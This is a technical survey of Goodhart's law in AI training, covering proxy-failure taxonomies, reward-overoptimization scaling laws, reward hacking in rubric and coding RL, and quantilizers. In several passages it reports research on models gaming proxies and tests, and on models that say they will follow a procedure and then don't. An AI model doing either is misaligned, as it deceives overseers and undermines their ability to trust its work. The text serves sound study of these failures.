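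In the *extremal* variant, optimization pushes the system into a range where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so a formula that predicts damage from measured wind speed fails in the worst storms.

In the *causal* variant, the regulator's intervention breaks the relationship. A company might use a model of local wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, then build so many that they slow the wind.

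In the *adversarial* variant, another agent with different goals breaks the link between the proxy and the intended goal. In a famous and possibly untrue story, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

### When selection helps, stalls or does harm

The calculation above assumes that the goal, like the noise, is normally distributed, which Manheim and Garrabrant did not specify. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, showed how much such assumptions matter. They write the proxy as $M = G + \xi$, where $\xi$ is the error. The effect on $G$ of increasingly extreme selection on $M$ depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how quickly large values become rare. A normal variable with standard deviation 1 practically never exceeds 10, while a power-law variable might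 do so once in a thousand draws.

| Goal | Error, independent of the goal | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | The proxy becomes an almost perfect guide to the goal |
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps improving, while its correlation with the proxy slowly fades |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | The goal improves, then levels off |
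| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | The goal improves, then falls back to its average without selection |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a Goodhart effect *weak* when further selection is useless and *strong* when it does harm. Heavy-tailed errors do harm because an error that has to be large tends to be much larger than necessary. For example, if the proxy threshold is 10 and errors follow a power law under which those of at least $x$ average $1.5x$, an option with goal value 1 needs an error of at least 9 to pass, and then scores 14.5 on average. An option with goal value 0 needs an error of at least 10 and then scores 15 on average, so among the options that pass, the worse ones tend to score higher.

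Harm here means losing earlier gains. If the error is independent of the goal, a better option is always at least as likely to pass the threshold, so selection can't push the average goal value below its starting point. The average can fall below that point only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which bad options have heavier-tailed errors and the average goal value falls without limit.

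*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) further studies cases where the error depends on the goal. In one example, the goal averages 1 without selection, and options with low goal values tend to have large errors. By the paper's formula, options with a proxy above 100 have an average goal of about 0.0001 if the density of the error falls as the cube of its size, and about 0.000001 if it falls as the fourth power. The lighter tail does more harm in this example, so heavier tails are not always worse when the error depends on the goal.

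Nobody knows the tail of the error for a general-purpose AI system. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance and need a principled limit on optimization. Not knowing the tail is a good reason for caution, but it is weaker support for the paper's further suggestion that strong Goodhart effects are plausibly the default. That suggestion would require evidence about actual errors. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the proxy does worse than one that ignores it, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. A less capable agent can still benefit from the proxy.

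El-Mhamdi and Hoang only cite the taxonomy, describing it as an attempt to separate root causes, and Majka and El-Mhamdi add that it doesn't fully formalize the problem. Yet their equation is the same as the one for the taxonomy's regressional variant, and their results correct Manheim and Garrabrant's account of it. When the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the proxy gets better in the tail, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant held that an inexact proxy necessarily diverges from the goal there. Heavy-tailed errors can make this supposedly mild variant harmful, and can also make the KL penalty used in RLHF ineffective.

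### How rarely a proxy is unhackable

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when a proxy is safe no matter how a system optimizes it. They call a proxy reward and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies where one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward.

In their example, a person wants a robot to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and values each room at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot must either clean each room or leave it uncleaned.

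The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. One policy always cleans only the attic, for a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90 percent of the time, for a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Skalse and his coauthors prove that, over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for all policies. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies doesn't change this. Other unhackable proxies are guaranteed to exist only when the set of policies is finite.

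The definition counts any disagreement, however small or unlikely to matter, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict and point out that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a milder definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, under which hacking occurs when the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. By that standard, the robot that cleans the attic and bedroom is hacking only if the reference policy cleans more than two rooms on average.

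Skalse's group only cites the taxonomy, as a list of mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and no proof depends on it.

### A geometric account

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) explains why true reward often rises and then falls in Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. The paper represents each policy by how often the agent takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a shape with flat faces, and each reward is a direction, with policies farther along it earning more of that reward.

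To illustrate the mechanism with a simplified example, suppose a system has three hours to write a report. A page of substance takes an hour and a page of padding takes half an hour, with at most four pages of padding. The true reward counts pages of substance, while the proxy counts all pages. Starting from half a page of each, the steepest way to raise the proxy is to add both equally, until two pages of each fill the three hours. After that, the system can raise the proxy only by replacing substance with padding, and it ends with one page of substance and four of padding. The proxy rises from 1 to 4 to 5, while the true reward rises from 0.5 to 2 and then falls to 1.

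Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. The designer supplies an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below a threshold set by that angle. In the example, the angle is 45 degrees and the threshold is 1. The gain per unit falls from 1.41 to 0.45 when time runs out, so training stops at two pages of each.

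In experiments on small simulated worlds, true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3 percent of cases. That figure depends on the choice of proxies, which were blends of the true reward and a random one. The stopping rule prevented every drop but lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the designer underestimates the angle, the rule no longer guarantees that true reward won't drop.

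The mechanism looks extremal because the problem starts at a boundary, but Karwowski and colleagues don't classify it. They cite the taxonomy only as an elaboration of Goodhart's law.

### A classification without theorems

Manheim and Garrabrant give definitions but no results, and the definitions are uneven. The regressional equation can be used in a calculation once someone adds a distribution for the goal. The regime-change equation sets $G = M + x$ up to some boundary and $G = M + y$ beyond it, so it predicts nothing until someone finds the boundary and the two constants. They give mostly diagrams for the causal variant.

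Writing out proofs would also have exposed a small error. In one adversarial model, an agent with goal $G_A$ selects on $G_A \cdot X$, where $X$ is the error in the regulator's proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant state that $G_A$ and $G_A \cdot X$ are initially uncorrelated if $X$ is normal with mean $\mu$. But if $G_A$ and $X$ are independent, the covariance is $\mu$ times the variance of $G_A$, so the statement holds only for $\mu = 0$. The taxonomy is perhaps only half a formalism, since it provides a useful vocabulary but only sketches its models.

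### What people have used the classes for

Gao and colleagues made the most thorough use of the taxonomy, discussing their curves of proxy and gold reward under its headings. They expected causal effects to look much like regressional ones in their data. They did not expect adversarial effects, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy.

Some recent papers use only one of the four classes. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) studies models that say they will follow a procedure and then don't. For example, a model might say it will read each file individually but then fetch them all at once. Nine human raters couldn't reliably detect this from the text. The paper presents its theorem about such cases as an instance of regressional Goodhart. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) derives a formula for how an agent changes its reports in response to a scoring rule, and calls this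 causal Goodhart. Both papers use the label only in remarks on a finished result, and neither proof needs it.

*A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent* (2026) comes closer to a diagnosis. Its agent modifies itself and keeps changes that score well on test tasks. Over six runs, the accepted changes seemed to gain 0.0064 on the tasks used to select them, while the final agents lost 0.0486 on fresh tasks. The paper attributes the gap to selection, which is the regressional mechanism, and rules out noise. Ruling out noise seems too confident for averages over 20 episodes. Regressional selection also can't do worse than accepting changes at random, so if the loss is real, either the typical change was harmful or another mechanism contributed.

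Other papers cite the taxonomy only for the general idea. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) cites it for Strathern's slogan, and Aouad and colleagues cite it for the point that too much optimization backfires. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) notes only that variants exist.

Two 2026 papers offer rival classifications. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues sort reward hacks by what the model exploits: surface features, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator or the environment. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* distinguishes agents that game a fixed evaluation from agents that degrade the evaluation itself. A developer can often see from a transcript that a model rewrote its tests, but usually needs an experiment to find out why a correlation broke.

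### Do the classes overlap too much?

Critics object that the classes overlap and that the taxonomy gives no way to tell which one a failing system shows. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, adds that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that the original law wasn't about regressional effects. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that the forms often occur together, but think it useful to define them separately. Their reply is fair as far as it goes, because a failure can have several causes that need different remedies. For example, shrinking an estimate helps with noise, but it doesn't stop people from gaming a measure, as the cobra breeders did.

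Even careful users of the taxonomy disagree about its labels. In *The Compliance Gap*, a model can improve its text without changing its behavior, which resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, a causal effect. The agent in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* responds to the scoring rule in its own interest, which arguably makes the effect adversarial. Gao's group gives the example of a reward model that favors long answers because informative answers tend to be long, and calls selection on length causal, but under the original definitions, selection without intervention can't produce a causal effect.

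Experiments could separate some of the classes. One could test whether length is a causal problem by comparing naturally long answers with padded ones. If only the padded answers are worse than expected, the intervention is the cause. The taxonomy suggests such tests but doesn't specify them, so the objection largely stands.

### The five tests

The taxonomy fails the test of whether other researchers have used it to produce new results. The tail theorems, the unhackability result and the geometric account don't depend on it, and the 2026 papers that name one of its classes apply the label after reaching their results.

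There is little sign that developers use the taxonomy. OpenAI researchers used its classes to interpret an experiment rather than to decide how to train a model.

The taxonomy mostly makes no predictions that an experiment could refute. The one clear correction to it, about how proxies behave in the tail of a distribution, came from a theorem.

The names of the four categories have lasted much better than the mathematics. Later work does use $M = G + \xi$, but that is such a natural way to write a noisy measurement that its use is little evidence that the work took it from the taxonomy.

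Manheim and Garrabrant wanted to specify the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law more clearly and help people understand the failures it describes. They partly succeeded, since researchers can now say that a proxy failed through noise, extrapolation, intervention or an opponent, even if they don't always agree on which.

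## Measured laws of reward overoptimization

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how far one can optimize a particular proxy before results get worse, and fitted curves to their data. The four-way taxonomy classifies the ways a proxy can fail but doesn't quantify this limit.

### A model in place of the human

The OpenAI group let a model stand in for human judges because fitting a curve takes a great many judgments, which are expensive to collect from people. The experiment had four steps:

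1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had earlier trained on human comparisons, played the human. Its score was the gold reward.
2. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer with the higher gold reward.
3. The researchers trained proxy reward models on 90 percent of these labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimized a policy against one proxy at a time, by best-of-$n$ sampling or by reinforcement learning, and recorded both rewards as the policy moved away from the reference policy.

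They set the reference policy's average reward to 0 and scaled the gold rewards to a variance of 1.

Results on a single question are erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer ranked highest out of 10 by a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The highest-ranked out of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Averaged over many questions, the gold reward smoothly rises, levels off and falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

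### The two curves and where they peak

The two fitted formulas for the gold reward, with $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as before, are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later.

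For best-of-$n$, the slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$ is zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold reward peaks at a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives $\alpha/2\beta$, the peak's position, as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, which puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ with a height of $\beta d$. The gold reward falls back to its starting level when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak for best-of-$n$, and $e^2$ (about 7.4) times for reinforcement learning.

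The paper shows its fitted values only in graphs, so the following numbers are invented. For best-of-$n$ with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, choosing from about 6 answers puts the policy 1 nat from the reference policy, and the gold reward is 0.75. The gold reward peaks at 1.0 at 4 nats, which takes about 150 answers. It falls back to 0.75 at 9 nats, or 22,000 answers, and would reach zero at 16 nats. For reinforcement learning with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.24$, the gold reward is 0.87 at 4 nats, peaks at 1.08 near 20 nats, is still 0.81 at 64 nats and reaches zero at about 148 nats.

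These numbers are modeled on two real findings. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$, and it peaked somewhat higher. Best-of-$n$ only chooses among answers sampled from the reference policy, so its divergence grows like $\log n$. Each reinforcement learning step modifies a policy that earlier steps have already changed, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A policy can also move away from the reference policy in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward, such as switching to British spelling. Gao and his coauthors therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods optimize. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward.

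The reinforcement learning formula is little more than a good fit to the data. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, which can't be right. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ removes the problem, but that version extrapolated worse.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better, and the coefficients followed approximately logarithmic trends in the number of proxy parameters. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ worked for all proxy sizes, while $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. Because $\beta$ sits in an exponent, small changes in it shift the peak considerably. If $\beta$ in the example falls from 0.24 to 0.20, the peak rises from 1.08 to 1.48 and moves from 20 nats to 55. A developer could in principle fit the trend on small proxies and use it to predict the peak for a larger one.

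The amount of preference data had a less regular effect, and Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, adding new comparisons helped, but going over the same ones four times did not increase gold reward.

The gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same too. This was unexpected, because a stronger policy might find a proxy's errors sooner. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, cautions that these results rest on only two policy sizes.

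"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also varied the KL penalty. A larger penalty made the policy settle closer to the reference policy but didn't change the gold reward at any given divergence, so it worked like early stopping. The researchers suspected that this result was sensitive to their training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty selects a point on the curve without improving the curve, whatever theoretical guarantees come from staying near a reference policy. The penalty also widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, so the researchers left it out of their other experiments.

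Finally, they used the law to predict what happens when developers collect fresh labels and train a new proxy partway through. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$ with unchanged coefficients, the total is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k.$$

In the example, two rounds instead of one would add 0.75 to the gold reward at the old peak. According to the paper, this could hold only up to some number of rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested the idea, again with a gold reward model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds. The prediction was right about the direction, but its assumption of constant coefficients seems to fail fairly soon.

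### The same rise and fall without a reward model

Some newer methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons and defines an answer's reward as how much the policy has raised its probability relative to the reference policy. One might expect overoptimization to disappear, since there is no separate proxy to exploit.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train the policy without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven penalty strengths. Quality rose and then fell as the models diverged further from their starting point. With the loosest penalties, the best results came after a quarter of the training data.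 The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately, and the largest model did so much less. This differs from the 2022 finding on policy size, perhaps because the policy in these methods also serves as the reward model.

Their explanation is that the comparisons leave too much undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the reverse. DPO's training objective then depends only on the ratio of the probabilities the policy gives those two answers. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them satisfies the objective perfectly, but so can one that puts nearly all its probability on the third answer, which nobody has judged.

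The logarithmic formula fitted better here than a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ (the square root of the divergence), the form of the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about as well. The experiment therefore supports a curve that rises and then falls as $d$ increases, but can't determine which of the two formulas describes it.

### How much divergence the data can support

Aouad and colleagues took up the question of data in September 2026. In their model, every possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. A policy sees the results of $M$ comparisons and then picks an answer, staying within $K$ nats of a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its average gain $\Delta$ over the reference policy satisfies

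$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof limits the gain in two ways. One limit comes from the divergence. For any quantity $f$, a standard inequality bounds its average under the new policy by $K$ plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the reference policy. Let $f$ be $t$ times the reward's excess over its mean, for some positive number $t$. Since the reference policy picks blindly, the reward is an ordinary normal draw and the logarithm is $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Hence

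$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2},$$

and the best choice, $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The other limit comes from the data. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and provide no information about any others. A policy therefore can't do better than the best of about $2pM$ normal draws, whose expected maximum is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

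Divergence beyond about $\log(pM)$ nats therefore brings no further gain. Doubling the data raises this limit by $\log 2$, or about 0.7 nats. For example, if $pM$ is 1,000, the data support 7.6 nats and a gain of at most 3.90 standard deviations. Twice the data would support 8.3 nats and 4.07 standard deviations, a 4 percent increase in the maximum gain.

Even 0.7 nats may be too high, because that figure comes from the upper bound. To show that a policy can get near the bound, Aouad's team compared every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers. That procedure supports only about 0.35 extra nats each time $M$ doubles.

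They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The datasets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 for each of 1,000 prompts in the largest. For each proxy, they took the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ could reach with up to 8,192 answers, then fitted a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ to these peaks. The line explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation when the labels contained no noise, and 95 to 96 percent when random noise changed a third of them. The results were nearly the same with a method that reweights answers as an idealized form of reinforcement learning would.

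The evidence clearly rules out growth like $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, which explained only 57 and 80 percent of the variation for the smallest proxy. The evidence for the exact form is weaker. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fit about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, because the two are almost linearly related over this range, though the noiseless runs with larger proxies favored $\sqrt{\log M}$. The fits also cover only the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs, so they support the 0.7-nat rule only indirectly.

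The theory also doesn't account for the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured. The proof that a policy can approach the ceiling uses an ideal proxy, equal to the expected gold reward given the labels. With such a proxy, excess divergence neither raises nor lowers gold reward. The fall must therefore come from differences between a trained proxy and the ideal one, which the 2026 law doesn't describe.

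### Do the laws describe people?

All of these curves come from models trained to score well with other models, which can be poor substitutes for human judges. On the sponge riddle, the gold model gave the highest reward in the published series, 0.55, to an answer about potholes, ahead of "A sponge". The paper also acknowledges that its design can't capture a second gap, between what people choose and what they really want. For example, a labeler may pick an answer that only looks right.

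Two experiments with real judges found the same rise and fall. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which predates the laws, describes policies trained against a reward model with varying penalties. Labelers compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

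In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), crowdworkers supplied the training comparisons and judged the resulting models. Under reinforcement learning, best-of-$n$ and a third method, the models' win rates rose and then fell as optimization increased. The researchers repeated the experiment with simulated labelers. The fall also appeared with a pool of 13 differently prompted labelers whose training labels included added random errors. It did not appear with a single GPT-4 prompt, although that prompt agreed with the human majority slightly more often than the pool did (68 against 65 percent). Judged with that prompt, best-of-1,024 looked much better than reinforcement learning, while human judges found the opposite.

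The single-prompt judge was too consistent, scoring 0.10 on a measure of how much a judge's answers vary, compared with 0.35 for people. The OpenAI gold model was perfectly consistent by design, so its curves may well make proxies trained on human labels look better than they are. The hump is well supported for people, but neither experiment fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to human judgments, so their values apply only to the simulation.

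### Reasoning models and coding agents

Much current reinforcement learning uses other rewards, such as a program's check of the final answer or a language model's grade of a response against a rubric (a list of criteria). These are still proxies. As Wang and colleagues point out, a program that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same score as a sound derivation.

Training against rubrics produces the familiar overoptimization curve. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with a weaker judge and periodically graded them with a stronger one. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. Ignoring a random 30 to 50 percent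 of the rubric criteria at each step barely changed the peaks but made most of the declines smaller.

Judge quality matters here much as proxy size did in 2022. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak and a strong judge during medical training. On a separate health benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving to the end. They checked progress with a panel of three leading models, which agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Of the criteria that the weak judge newly credited, the share that all three models rejected started near 39 percent and grew by about 25 points, whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. This adds to the evidence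 that policy size matters little.

But even with the strong judge, it was still unclear what should count as gold. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while those who gave an overall verdict without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

Sometimes the gold reward never rises. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) rewarded a model for citations, legal jargon and length, and measured true performance against the known answers to yes-or-no legal questions. Accuracy fell from 50 to 7 percent because the model learned to write until it hit the length limit, which cut off its final answer line. The proxy had little to do with correctness from the start, so optimizing it produced no initial gain.

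Coding tasks fit the smooth curves least well. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), eight models trained on a proxy reward while researchers monitored a withheld true reward. Only two learned to exploit the proxy. The researchers then took models that had not exploited it and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 examples, 1.2 percent of which showed hacking. In the next round of reinforcement learning, these models learned to hack within 100 steps. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that the step at which hacking takes over varies widely, even between repeated runs of the same recipe. They therefore predict a distribution of onset times, using a simulator fitted to a handful of smaller runs. The simulator helped them find an ordering of training tasks that let training run 96.6 percent longer before hacking set in.

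A likely reason for the difference is that a text reward model has many small errors, which a policy exploits gradually, while a coding environment may have one large loophole, which has little effect until the policy finds it. Gao and colleagues warned that their laws might break down for more capable systems that actively manipulate the proxy. These five studies also track training by steps instead of KL divergence, so their results can test the rise and fall but not the formulas.

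### The five tests

The laws easily pass the test of whether others have built new results on them. Outside groups have extended them to cover direct preference methods, repeated rounds of training and the amount of data. Others have also reused the experimental design. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), for example, uses a gold model and smaller proxies to test whether combining several reward models reduces overoptimization.

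It is harder to tell whether developers use these laws. Researchers at Scale AI, which produced both rubric papers, grade their models with a stronger judge during training, and a developer could easily do the same to decide when to stop. But these are research experiments, and none of the work above describes a company using fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to choose the length of a production run. The KL penalty is widely used, but it predates the laws.

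The laws have done very well in experiments. A prediction made in advance from the best-of-$n$ formula held, and human judges have confirmed the rise and fall. Experiments have also shown limits, such as the leveling off after three rounds and the irregular onset of hacking in code.

Later work has kept some of the mathematics. The 2024 work reuses the reinforcement learning formula, and the 2026 law keeps the square root of the divergence but drops $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Most recent work on rubrics and code keeps only the comparison between a proxy and a better measure.

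The 2022 paper's stated aim was to measure the size of the effect and how it scales, to predict how far one can safely optimize a learned reward model. The paper achieved this for proxy size in its own simulation, but not for data or human preferences. The 2026 law now gives a partial answer for data, and nobody has yet published comparable coefficients for human preferences.

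## Quantilizers and the KL penalty in language-model training

A quantilizer is an agent that ranks its possible actions by estimated utility and picks at random from the top fraction instead of taking the best one. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the design in a 2016 workshop paper. Like the KL penalty in RLHF, a quantilizer's random choice keeps an optimizer close to a trusted starting point. The design also has a theorem about harms that people overlooked when writing the utility function. Developers train language models with the KL penalty rather than with quantilizers, so it matters whether the penalty protects against the same harms.

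### What a quantilizer guarantees

A quantilizer needs a base distribution $p$ over actions, an estimate of each action's utility, and a fraction $q$. The base distribution might describe how likely a person is to take each action. The quantilizer keeps the actions with the highest estimated utility that together have probability $q$ under $p$, and samples from them in proportion to $p$. With $q = 1$, it imitates the base distribution. As $q$ approaches zero, it turns into a maximizer limited to actions that are possible under $p$.

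The post announcing Taylor's paper, MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that is supposed to reduce cancer rates and could do so by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. People almost never act that way, so a quantilizer based on human behavior almost never would either. The proof takes three lines. Let $P$ be the quantilizer's policy and $c(a) \ge 0$ the harm done by action $a$, which the designers don't need to know:

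1. The quantilizer drops some actions and divides the probability of the rest by $q$, so $P(a) \le p(a)/q$ for every action.
2. Since $c(a)$ is never negative, $P(a)\,c(a) \le p(a)\,c(a)/q$.
3. Summing over all actions, the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution.

With $q = 0.1$ the expected harm is at most 10 times the base level, and with $q = 0.01$ at most 100 times.

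Taylor also proved that no other policy achieves higher expected utility under the same constraint, which requires expected harm to stay within $1/q$ times the base level for every harm function. For a harm function that is zero except at a single action $a$, the constraint reduces to $P(a) \le p(a)/q$, so each action's probability is capped. A quantilizer gets the most expected utility under these caps because it gives the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

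A quantilizer's guarantee is useful only if the base distribution is fairly safe, and it assumes that unknown effects can only be harmful. Ryan Carey examined the second assumption in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019). He divided what designers want into an explicit reward and an implicit reward that they convey only through demonstrations. If the implicit reward has an upper limit, a quantilizer offers the best guarantee. If it has only a lower limit, either pure imitation or pure maximization offers a better guarantee. If it has no limits, only imitation offers any guarantee.

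The last case may be common. Suppose ordinary human actions cause, on average, 1,000 units of unforeseen harm and 1,000 units of unforeseen benefit. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ might then cause 100,000 units of harm and none of the benefit without violating the theorem. MIRI acknowledges this problem in its announcement.

It also acknowledges a problem with repeated decisions. If an agent makes two decisions with $q = 1/8$ each, a particular pair of actions can become 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. If a language model picked each of 500 tokens from the top half of its options, a particular answer could become $2^{500}$ times as likely. The guarantee is therefore useful only if designers apply it to a whole answer, or to an agent's whole course of action.

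Carey tested quantilizers on a toy car, a simulated hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a faulty proxy reward. He approximated a quantilizer by training a network to imitate the human demonstrations that scored highest on the proxy. In all three tasks the quantilizer beat a reinforcement learner that exploited the proxy. On the hopping robot, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also clearly beat imitating all the demonstrations, but on the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than this baseline. Pinball was the only task that met the theorem's conditions, so the theory was a poor predictor of where the method would work.

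### The optimum under a KL penalty

The KL penalty also has a simple ideal solution. Writing $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty (the $\lambda$ of the first section), training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Define a policy that reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

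Solving this for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting that into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. In the first section's two-summary example, the factors are $e^{0.6/0.5} \approx 3.3$ for A and $e^{0.8/0.5} \approx 5.0$ for B, so training settles at 60 percent for B.

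Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as an update of beliefs. The reference policy is the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ acts as the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. Reinforcement learning then amounts to variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior. In the thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak adds that the penalty follows from the inference problem. Without the penalty, the optimum would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on simulating reinforcement learning for black-box agents, restates the proof.

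The Bayesian reading also shows a weakness, because the update treats errors in the proxy reward as evidence, and enough evidence can overwhelm any prior. For example, a reward difference of $13.8\beta$ cancels prior odds of a million to one.

Best-of-$n$ sampling is a third way to stay near a reference policy. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the $n$ samples, and the probability of that is at most $n$ times its base probability. Best-of-100 therefore has the same worst-case guarantee as a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$. The table assumes that no two answers tie.

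| Method | Factor applied to an answer's base probability | Largest factor | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | $1/q$ in the top fraction $q$, otherwise 0 | $1/q$ | $\log(1/q)$ |
| Best-of-$n$ | $n u^{n-1}$, where $u$ is the share of base answers that score lower | $n$ | $\log n - (n-1)/n$ |
| Optimum under a KL penalty | $e^{r/\beta}/Z$ | No limit that holds for all rewards | Depends on the rewards and $\beta$ |

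As the optimality theorem implies, the quantilizer scores slightly higher under the same cap. Its answers average the 99.5th percentile of proxy reward, compared with the 99.0th for best-of-100.

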